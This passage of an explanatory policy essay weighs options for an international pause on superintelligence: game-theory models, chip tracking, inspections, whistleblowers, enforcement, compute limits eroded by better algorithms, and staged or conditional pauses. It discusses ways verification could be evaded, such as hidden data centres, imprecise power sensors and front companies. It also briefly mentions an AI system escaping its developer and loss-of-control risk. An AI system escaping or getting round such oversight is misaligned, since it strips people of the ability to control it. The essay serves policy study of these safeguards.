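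In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If the front-runner would win 88% of the time when both states paused, with the same low uncertainty and winner-takes-all prize as before, it would always keep to a joint pause because it has so little to gain from racing. The laggard would keep to one only if it considered catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad as victory is good, compared with 1.6 times when the two states are level. If both states consider catastrophe between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as victory is good, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. On this account, China, as the laggard, would be the harder country to hold to an agreement.

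The worked example gives nearly the opposite result. If both states race and the leader wins 90% of the time, the leader's expected payoff is 80 − 580*p*. This is better than the 20 it gets from joint restraint when the risk *p* is below about 10%. At a risk of 5%, the leader would therefore refuse to sign, while the laggard, which expects −101 from the race, would gladly accept a joint pause.

The two results differ because of what happens after the pause. Roussel and colleagues assume that the front-runner keeps its lead and probably wins later, in safety. In the worked example, a pause leaves the two states permanently equal. A short pause that preserved America's lead might appeal to the United States but tempt China to cheat. Under a long pause that ended in a joint project, as MIRI suggests, the United States would give up an advantage that China never had. The public positions of late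 2026 look more like the second case, with Xi asking for coordination and Trump refusing global rules. Both leaders also have other motives, such as Xi's wish for American chips.

Epoch AI's figure also makes the countries look further apart than they are. It compares two sites, and its fourteenfold gap in compute amounts to a lead of only about 14 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company could catch up within about six months if American companies paused. If American leaders expect their advantage to shrink, they have a reason to negotiate while they still have it.

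For now the United States is trying to widen the gap with China. It tightened its restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. The curbs may give American developers more time to be careful, but they also give China reason to think the United States intends to win, a belief that makes joint restraint collapse in a trust dilemma.

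### Wood's seven points of agreement

Wood does not expect rivals to become friends before they cooperate. He thinks that enough powerful countries could reach an agreement, probably in stages, if they came to share seven beliefs:

1. Limiting ASI is in each country's own interest, since there is no point in winning a "suicide race".
2. Passive AI can deliver the major benefits that countries hope to get from advanced AI.
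3. Good ideas already exist for policies to prevent dangerous AI, such as controls on vast computing resources.
4. Good ideas also exist for monitoring those policies and for stopping groups that have not accepted them.
5. National leaders can remain "masters within their own realms".
6. Countries can change the rules as they learn more.
7. The framework is unfinished, but people can develop it rapidly if they have enough resources.

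The belief in mutual self-interest is the most important one, because Wood expects governments to keep putting the subject off without it. The two game-theory papers support this belief if leaders see a substantial risk. The incidents of 2026 and the British institute's doubts about safety methods have made such a risk harder to dismiss, but Trump's speech shows that a leader can still dismiss it.

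Evidence that passive AI can replace ASI remains incomplete, but believing that it can would make states much more willing to agree to restraint. If passive AI raised the value of joint restraint in the worked example from 20 to 60, a state would gain from breaking a pause only if the risk were below about 7%, instead of 13%. Better cancer drugs from narrow systems could therefore make a pause easier to agree on, even if nobody changed their opinion about the danger of ASI.

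Wood is right that ideas for policy and monitoring exist. ControlAI and MIRI have written detailed rules, but no pair of rival states has tried them, and the existence of rules doesn't show that the monitoring would work. Wood is also right that a treaty can be adaptable, as MIRI's draft is, though a deadlock could prevent changes when they are needed.

Wood's promise about sovereignty is his least convincing. MIRI's draft would give each country's inspectors a veto over the other's medium-sized training runs. Leaders would still run their own schools, courts and armies, but they would give up control over a technology they consider vital to national power. Trump objects to much milder rules on the same grounds. Wood could reply that states often accept such limits when their rivals do, and that losing control to an ASI would end sovereignty altogether. That is a good reason to accept the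 limits, but they would still reduce each state's sovereignty.

Governments also show little sign that they could finish the framework quickly. By mid-November, the United States and China had not announced who would answer a hotline they had agreed on in September.

Wood insists that both countries join an agreement because they are the most likely to build ASI. If either stayed out, it would keep racing, and the members would have to choose between racing too and falling behind. An agreement among only Europe, Japan and Brazil could not solve this problem, however strict its terms. But it could still pressure the two leaders, for instance by closing its members' markets to unsafe AI, as Aguirre proposes.

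To attract other countries, Wood would guarantee a substantial share of the benefits of passive AI to those that give up some of their own AI ambitions. This could be valuable to a country with no prospect of building frontier models, which would get medicines and productive software in return for forgoing development it could not afford anyway. The offer is much weaker for the United States and China, since each can already build passive AI for itself. They would also have to pay for the guarantee, and each would have to let its rival benefit from some of the same systems.

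## How a restriction could be checked, enforced and kept in force

Governments that want joint restraint need evidence that the others are complying. Inspectors would have to look for different things under each option, with the narrowest search under careful development and the widest under a pause on all new AI.

### What inspectors would have to observe

Under careful development, inspectors visit known companies, which can use their records to prove that they ran the required tests and acted on the results. Under a single-actor restriction, inspectors must also establish that no rival project exists anywhere in the world, which no company's records can prove. An ASI pause forbids a list of steps, some of which, such as inventing a better training method, don't require a large project. An all-AI pause forbids every general improvement, including better software around an old model. A programmer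 could make such an improvement on an office computer, so inspectors would have to watch much of the software industry.

The biggest jump in difficulty is from an ASI pause to an all-AI pause, because an all-AI pause cannot rely heavily on the fact that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. An ASI pause and a single-actor restriction both can. These two also need much the same search for hidden projects, though the single-actor restriction requires watching the permitted developer as well.

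Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break down the checking of rules on large-scale AI, by which they mean work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors need to answer four questions:

1. Did the developer use its chips as it declared?
2. Did that use comply with the rules?
3. Did known data centres do any undeclared work?
4. Are there any hidden data centres?

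Careful development mainly needs answers to the first two questions, while the other options need answers to all four. A rational cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, the cheat will build a hidden data centre and have a 60% chance of escaping detection.

Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent methods for each question. They describe six "layers": security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence services. If each layer caught only 30% of violations, the six together would catch 88%, provided they failed independently. That assumption is optimistic, because a state that kept its project small and its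 staff loyal would weaken the last three layers at once.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

Tracking starts at the factory because so few companies can make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory that AI chips use. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors would certify the destruction of old ones. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

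This system would detect new chips that went missing, but not chips bought before the treaty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million Nvidia H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, working together, could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. Serial numbers, sales records and spot checks would work today, but no government has yet applied them to the whole world's supply.

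The next step is a register of existing clusters. Owners of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would declare them within 120 days. They would keep ownership, but many would have to move their chips into monitored buildings and use them remotely. The register would help to expose secret projects even though they would not declare their clusters, because inspectors who found an undeclared cluster would not need to work out what it was for. Governments could introduce this rule without new technology.

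Satellites and electricity data can reveal the largest undeclared sites. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts. A site of that size has substations, transmission lines and a lot of waste heat. Analysts can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s today, but smaller ones are much harder to see. A state could also put a data centre underground or inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all the smelters.

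Their timetable for finding clusters shows how the job gets slower as the clusters shrink:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration | Most useful evidence for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same, and monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, black market, whistleblowers, inspections |
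| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | The same |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black market, whistleblowers |

The vast majority of chips are in relatively few facilities, so inspectors could quickly cover most of the world's AI computing power. But a treaty meant to prevent even a single secret project would have to cover the rest too. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which satellites would miss.

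An inspector inside a large data centre will recognise it immediately, but getting in is difficult. Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, and other members could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. However, each of these "challenge inspections" needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft borrows the procedure, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

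### What the chips are doing

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether its chips are running a legal old model or training a forbidden new one. One crude way to allow the first but prevent the second is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 methods needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. This would work today, but it would fail against a training method that needed less communication.

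Chips could also provide evidence of how they were used. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a log and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Confidential Computing would let inspectors test the model without seeing its weights. Baker and colleagues think these features could give inspectors a clearer view than any other method, but they doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technologies in 2024. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

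Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can examine them and fit them to existing chips. A sensor on the power supply estimates how much computing the chips did. Inspectors then rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers they trust and check whether the declared jobs account for the total. If a data centre used far more power than its declared jobs required, it was probably also doing undeclared work.

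Imprecise sensors could let an operator hide computing work. If the sensors had a 5% margin of error at a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. With a 1% margin, it would take 12 days. MIRI's limit is far below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, but such a low limit is hard to police with imprecise sensors. A limit a thousand times higher would be easier to police but would leave a smaller safety margin.

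None of these devices is ready for a treaty between rivals. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that would withstand secret cheating by a state. Until then, they would post inspectors in data centres, add tamper-proof cameras, and switch off any chips whose use nobody could check. This kind of monitoring is familiar from nuclear sites, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Because the rest takes years, MIRI recommends starting on an "off switch", the equipment, laws and institutions needed for a halt, before governments agree that they want one.

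### What staff could reveal

Embedded evaluators can see things that no sensor measures, such as whether managers ignored a failed safety test. They suit careful development, and Anthropic has already committed to them. MIRI's draft would similarly place American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research, including former AI laboratories. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But embedded staff can only watch organisations that somebody has identified, they may grow too friendly with their hosts, and a rival's auditor may be a spy.

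Interviews can expose a hidden project when people's accounts do not match. Inspectors could talk to researchers and to the electricians and cooling engineers who build data centres. Nuclear inspectors already use interviews, though the method fails when people lie well or know little.

Whistleblowers can report almost any violation. Baker and colleagues would let employees read some of what their employer had declared, because they cannot report a false statement they have not seen. The same proposal includes regular in-person meetings, so that a government could not easily cut its staff off. MIRI's draft adds anonymous channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and cancels any contract that forbids whistleblowers to speak.

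A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people are involved. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 95%. With 30 people it would be 26%. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes at once, but these will become less useful as AI does more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. Someone breaking the rules could remove that training, but would need people to do it, and one of them might report the violation.

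### Why ideas are harder to watch than chips

Chips are easier to restrict than ideas for training AI more efficiently, because chips are expensive physical objects with known makers, and inspectors can confiscate them. A training idea can fit in a short message, and its inventor may need only a few ordinary computers to test it. Once people understand the method, inspectors cannot make them forget it.

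Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential to frontier development. Governments could track and interview many of these people. They could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Tracking all of them would be impractical and seriously intrusive.

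MIRI's list of approved training methods gives inspectors an indirect way to detect research into new methods. If a medium-sized training run used an unfamiliar method, somebody must have done research to find it. This check fails if researchers keep their discovery out of declared runs or pursue a different approach to AI that needs few chips.

AI that does research makes a research ban even harder to enforce. Inspectors can spot a large training run by its size, but an existing model searching for better algorithms may look like one writing ordinary software. Once AI can do such research well, inspectors will have to read people's requests to AI and its answers.

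### Penalties, force and non-members

Within a country, a regulator can withdraw a licence, impose fines or prosecute. These measures work against a company but not against a government that runs the forbidden project itself.

Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of a violation by another country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, the surrender of chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, members may use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. A government that does so must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

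These rules are much stronger against small countries than against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Each of those two could block a council decision against itself, and both have nuclear weapons. A country outside the treaty would not have promised to accept an attack without retaliating. MIRI itself warns that a system built on threats of sabotage could lead to war.

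Between the two great powers, the main penalty for cheating would probably be that the other state resumed racing. That threat could deter cheating even if inspection were imperfect. In the earlier worked example, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, joint restraint is worth 20 to each state, racing alone is worth 70, and a race between both is worth −25. If the rival resumes racing whenever it discovers cheating, a state gains by cheating only if the chance of discovery is below about 53%. If sanctions took another 50 from a state caught cheating, that threshold would fall to 34%.

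Detection has to be quick. A state with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, so a rival that noticed after six months might have no time left to respond.

MIRI's draft treaty would deny non-members AI chips and chip-making equipment unless its technical body made an exception. Members could also stop non-members from renting chips over the internet. Any country could regain access by joining and accepting inspectors, which gives countries that cannot make their own chips a reason to join. Members might instead build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. This would enforce the rules automatically, but those governments could also use shutdowns against one another. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve any shutdown.

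### What chip controls can do

The United States already restricts chips, though its aim is to stay ahead of China. The restrictions long had a large gap: Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to close it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts many American-owned customers.

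A pause would need a similar rule, since a ban on owning chips does little if anyone can rent them. Such rules depend heavily on data centres finding out who ultimately owns the companies that rent their chips, and a front company can hide that.

Chip controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This shows that foreign suppliers are losing some of their power to enforce a ban, though DeepSeek may still need Nvidia to train frontier models, which is harder than answering users. Inspectors would need access to Huawei's factories, which only China can grant, as well as TSMC's. MIRI considers control of chips very promising now but expects it to become much less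 so if the supply chain expands before controls are in place.

### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear arms control shows that detecting a violation does not necessarily stop it. After receiving intelligence from member states, the IAEA demanded a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not make it give up its weapons. To address this problem, MIRI's draft requires a country to give up its large chip clusters before it leaves the treaty. A country willing to break the treaty may ignore that requirement too, so the other members need a response they are prepared to carry out.

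A large violation of a ban can go undetected without inspections, as happened with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory and needs no rare material.

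Frontier AI is currently closer to the nuclear case than to the biological one, because the chips it needs, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. Each gain in efficiency moves it toward the biological case.

### How long a limit could hold

A simple formula shows how fast that could happen. Suppose dangerous AI would take a certain amount of compute to train today, and a treaty sets its ceiling *k* times lower. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of *f* each year, the requirement after *t* years is *f*ᵗ times smaller. It reaches the ceiling when *f*ᵗ = *k*, so the ceiling protects people for

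*t* = ln *k* / ln *f* years.

| Ceiling below danger level | *f* = 2 | *f* = 3 | *f* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 years | 8.4 years | 4 years |

The best-known estimate of *f* is about 3, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues use it in their treaty, and Genewein and colleagues assume the same rate in 2026. At that rate, MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold for 6.3 years if dangerous AI would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, or 4.2 years if 10²⁶ would be enough. Nobody knows the true figure. Progress is also uneven, and one invention as important as the transformer would immediately shorten that time by nearly two years. It is speculative but reasonable to warn that automated AI research might raise *f* to 10.

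Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) gives a much larger figure, estimating that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure does not belong in this formula because it measures the price of using AI, which can fall with cheaper chips or smaller models as well as better training. It is more useful for estimating how many copies of a capable model a hidden data centre could run than for estimating who could train one.

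The restrictions on research are the hardest part of the treaty to police, but they matter most for how long it lasts. When *f* is 3, making the ceiling ten times lower adds only 2.1 years. If a research ban instead reduced *f* from 3 to 1.5, the ceiling in the 1,000-fold case would hold for 17 years.

Governments could keep lowering the limit on training compute, but not forever. If dangerous AI takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today and the requirement keeps falling to a third each year, in about ten and a half years a single H100 could train it in four months. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips, and eventually for home computers. Baker and colleagues conclude that no limit set at a fixed amount of compute or a fixed capability is likely to work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to build defences. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough,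 because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to carry out than to defend against.

Waiting to start is also risky, because a ceiling that looks cautious when talks begin could be far too high by the time they end. METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), found that the length of the tasks AI can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would take, and most of its tasks involve software. At that pace, the tasks would become about 100 times longer during two years of negotiation. The trend should slow once a treaty takes effect, because part of it comes from larger training runs.

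Wood nevertheless thinks a pause could last because narrow AI would improve monitoring, people who understood the danger would report those who tried to build unsafe ASI, and passive AI would give everyone something to look forward to.

These hopes are compatible with the formula, which calculates when somebody could train dangerous AI within the limit, not whether anyone would. But if the number of groups with the ability grew tenfold, the share willing to use it would have to fall to a tenth to keep the danger constant. Fear might reduce willingness that much among governments and large companies, but it is less likely to deter every small group. Better monitoring is the most practical of the three reasons for hope, and it favours an ASI pause over an all-AI pause, which would also halt development of the monitoring tools.

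### Compute overhang

A long pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If hardware and spending kept growing at the rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, companies would end a five-year pause with about 740 times as much computing power as they had at the start. The first company to use it could skip several generations of AI, leaving researchers no chance to learn from the intermediate models. Any better methods found during the pause would make the jump larger. Critics cite this problem, known as the compute overhang, to argue that a pause could be more dangerous than steady progress.

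One reply is that companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train new models. If spending stayed flat while the price of computing fell, computing power would increase less than eightfold over five years. Some demand for chips would remain, however, because people would still want to run existing models.

Governments could also limit the stockpile of AI chips directly. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council cap the number made each year, and it forbids research into more efficient chips. Governments could also end the pause gradually. If they tripled the permitted size of training runs every six months, moving from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take about three years, and researchers could study the models at each stage. This works only if the agreement can still restrain companies after the main ban ends.

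The stockpile of chips is also dangerous during the pause, because anyone who broke the pause would need less time to build ASI. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for ASI. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI. As a result, a country with a large stock of chips might need only months.

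## Which option suits which beliefs, and when to switch

Wood's four options place very different demands on governments and developers, and each is likely to fail in its own way:

| | Careful development | Single-actor restriction | ASI pause | All-AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build toward ASI | Any organisation that follows the safety rules | One global body | Nobody | Nobody |
| What is forbidden | Nothing under voluntary promises; unsafe models under a strict law | Work that could lead to ASI, for everyone outside the body | Listed steps toward ASI | Every platform-level improvement |
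| What governments must do | Set standards, test models and perhaps block them | Stop all other projects and oversee the permitted one | Agree on the list, track chips and act against violators | The same, and supervise much ordinary software |
| What developers must do | Test models, admit evaluators and hold back unsafe models | Join the permitted body or stop | Stop the listed work | Stop improving AI and find new uses for what exists |
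| Who has to agree | The leading companies or a national legislature | The US, China and nearly everyone else, including on who runs the body | The US, China and nearly everyone else | The same countries, with fewer benefits to persuade them |
| What ends it | No fixed condition | No fixed condition; probably a safe ASI | People know how to make ASI safe | People know which improvements do not lead to ASI |
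| How it most likely fails | Competitors cut corners | The body loses control of its AI or abuses its power | A hidden project or better algorithms get around the limits | Governments never agree to it, or give it up as the costs grow |

### Four beliefs behind the choice

Two people could accept everything in this table and still choose different options, because they disagree about four things that nobody knows for certain.

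The choice depends partly on how hard it will be to make ASI safe. If present methods are good enough, governments mainly have to ensure that every developer uses them, which a strict law could do. If the problem is harder but solvable, a single permitted developer looks better, because it can work on safety for as long as it likes. If nobody can solve the problem, ASI will be unsafe whoever builds it, and only a pause helps.

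People also disagree about how soon ASI could come. If it is decades away, governments can improve their rules as they learn, and a pause today might waste public support they will need later. If it is three years away, they have to rely mostly on the laws and inspectors they already have.

Both pauses and a single global developer depend on other countries keeping their agreements, so these options are less suitable for someone who distrusts rival countries. Careful development and a purely national project can go ahead without China's consent.

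People who fear concentrated power have the most reason to oppose a single permitted developer. They also have some reason to worry about a pause, because its inspectors need authority over chips and research. Careful development doesn't fully prevent concentrated power either, since one company could still get far ahead of the rest.

### How timing and difficulty combine

AI governance researchers have compared three strategies across the first two beliefs. Under Cooperative Development, many developers continue under regulation, and the responsible ones use their lead to build defences, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous AI spreads. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies brings its laboratories under government control and races to build aligned AI first. Under a Global Moratorium, all countries stop developing AI above a certain level of capability.

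The comparison measures time until AI can fully replace a remote worker, which would probably happen before ASI. It rates the difficulty of alignment from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current methods are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, and levels 8 to 10 require fundamentally new approaches or mean that alignment is impossible. The preferred strategies are roughly these:

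| Time left | Easy (1–3) | Moderate (4–7) | Very hard (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if very little time is left | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development with a stronger government role, or Strategic Advantage | Moratorium, at least if under about 10 years are left |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |

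A moratorium can make sense even when alignment is easy, because a society with only a couple of years to prepare would be badly exposed to misuse and war. More surprisingly, in the bottom right corner, where over 20 years are left, the researchers would let development continue even if alignment were very hard, since somebody might invent a safer kind of AI in the meantime. This is reasonable only if governments would still be able to stop development in year 19. This long-timeline case also matters less now that automated AI research may be close.

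The grid assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no initial preference between them. The reader therefore has to consider trust in rivals and fear of concentrated power afterwards, and these can overturn the result. The researchers consider a moratorium the hardest of the three to achieve. They also warn that a partly successful one could be worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers and let others overtake them.

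### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four paths that governments might take and rates the dangers of each. Barnett and Scher work in the MIRI team that later wrote the draft treaty. They use "lock-in" to mean a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Closest of Wood's options | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
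|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Light-Touch*: companies develop AI with little government interference | Careful development, in a weak form | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| *US National Project*: the US government races to build ASI and control everyone else's AI | Single-actor restriction, but national | High | Low | High | High |
| *Threat of Sabotage*: states hold each other back by threatening to attack AI projects | None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
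| *Off Switch and Halt*: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | ASI pause | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings depend on beliefs that Barnett and Scher list in an appendix. They expect alignment to be hard, defences to lag behind attacks, and a Chinese ASI to be about as bad as an American one, because neither country would control its ASI. Someone who thinks alignment is easy should lower the first rating for the US National Project, but could still reject it over the risks of war and lock-in.

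The three "low" ratings for a Halt apply to a Halt that works. A treaty that failed to stop a secret project would deserve much worse ratings. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a Halt, and concede that it is not a complete strategy because people must still decide what comes after it.

Neither scheme includes a pause on all new AI or starts with the single global developer that Wood describes. Strategic Advantage and the US National Project both exclude China, so they would continue the race that Wood wants to end. Barnett and Scher mention a joint international project only as a possible step after a Halt.

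Their scenarios also leave out anything between Light-Touch and a Halt. A law like Amodei's, which would let the government block the training of a dangerous model, is much stricter than light regulation but would not stop AI progress. Cooperative Development covers this case. Wood leaves out the deliberate building of defences. He also leaves out mutual sabotage, which few people would choose but distrustful states could drift into.

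### Wood's plan to switch

Wood would begin with an ASI pause and write into the agreement that countries may have to switch to another option later. They would move to an all-AI pause if the "science of intelligence" went badly, and could let one global body build ASI if it went well.

He doesn't say who would make this decision. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would probably make it, each with a veto, so a dispute about the evidence would leave the ASI pause in place. That would be tolerable if the science is going well but dangerous if it is going badly.

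The evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Before each permitted training run, researchers could publish a forecast of the model's abilities, and inspectors could compare the forecast with the result. A long record of accurate forecasts would show that the science was working. But the clearest sign of failure would be a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had predicted, and by then it might be too late for the stricter pause. Countries could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to tighten the rules after a certain number of bad forecasts, even if all the models had been harmless.

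Switching to a single developer, as Wood proposes, needs more evidence than he asks for. With a good theory of capabilities, people would know what a system can do, but they would also need to know whether it will do what they want. No science of intelligence can show that the people in charge of the only ASI project will use their power well.

### Entering a halt in stages

Scher and colleagues describe a slower way into a pause, as an illustration and not a recommendation:

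1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and both countries begin tracking chips.
2. The two governments set up secure channels, tell each other about major training runs in advance, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems.
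3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways of checking them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. They develop superintelligence safely, using what they have learned.

Countries have built up arms control in a similar way, and the early steps require so little that countries can take them without agreeing that ASI is an emergency. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would fit into the second stage.

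The drawback is that companies could keep training larger models until the fourth stage. The plan has no dates, and countries move to the next stage when they have the political will, not when a test gives a certain result. Scher and colleagues themselves argue against waiting, because countries need to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Entering in stages is therefore safe only if countries can complete three rounds of diplomacy before anyone can build ASI.

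### Building the brakes first

Barnett and Scher mainly ask countries to "preserve the option to halt" by preparing an Off Switch, which is a more modest request than a halt. People who disagree about the danger could still support this. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories from AI companies, makes a similar request.

Once triggered, a halt would have three phases. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped from its developer. Next would come a pause of months or years, while they built the systems needed for the third phase, a moratorium that could last decades.

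Barnett and Scher don't say who would press the switch. It could be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. Any of the five permanent members could veto a Security Council decision. The US government could act faster, but only US companies would have to obey.

When to press it is also an open question. One of Barnett and Scher's examples of a model too dangerous to release is one that makes AI research five times as fast. A government might also treat such a model as a reason to stop development. That evidence would be convincing but would come late, because the model could already be speeding up work on its successor. To act earlier, governments would have to rely on forecasts, and a few damaging false alarms could make them reluctant to act again.

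Lifland (2026) would reverse the order and pause before the preparations are complete. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

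This plan starts early enough, but its second decision is difficult because arms control talks often take years. If a Chinese company could catch up within about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, American leaders would have about that long to judge whether talks were failing or just slow.

### Pauses that start when a test fails

A conditional pause lets development continue until a model reaches a level of danger defined in advance. Unlike stopping now, it lets researchers study more capable models and doesn't require anyone to give up existing work. It should also attract wider support, because few people will defend building a system that has just failed a serious safety test.

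A company can write such a rule for itself. Magic, which develops AI for programming, has promised to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has prepared tests for dangerous capabilities. It has also promised safety measures, including a pause in the worst case, if risk crosses a "red-line". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds the first promise clear but criticises the second because Magic does not define when it would pause or what would allow it to resume.

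The clear policy is also the better designed of the two, because it stops work when tests are missing, even if nobody has found a danger. However, Magic's own staff report the scores and its leaders act on them, so the people who would lose money from a pause decide whether to pause.

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits has a similar gap. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not settled the threshold or how a developer would pass. OpenAI also says it has paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The pause is a real sacrifice if it lasts, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence would lead OpenAI to end it.

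A trigger must leave time to react. Suppose governments needed six months to confirm a worrying result and enforce a pause. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR found, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about threefold in that time, and tenfold if they needed a year. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but by this measure governments would have to set the trigger at a third of the level they feared to allow for a six-month delay, or a tenth to allow for a year. Critics would then object, with some justification, that the model being stopped was harmless.

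Rules that do not depend on tests avoid this problem. Finke's limit on compute, which assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, would start on an agreed date. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would follow every significantly more capable model. But such rules are easier to attack as arbitrary or self-serving. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself.

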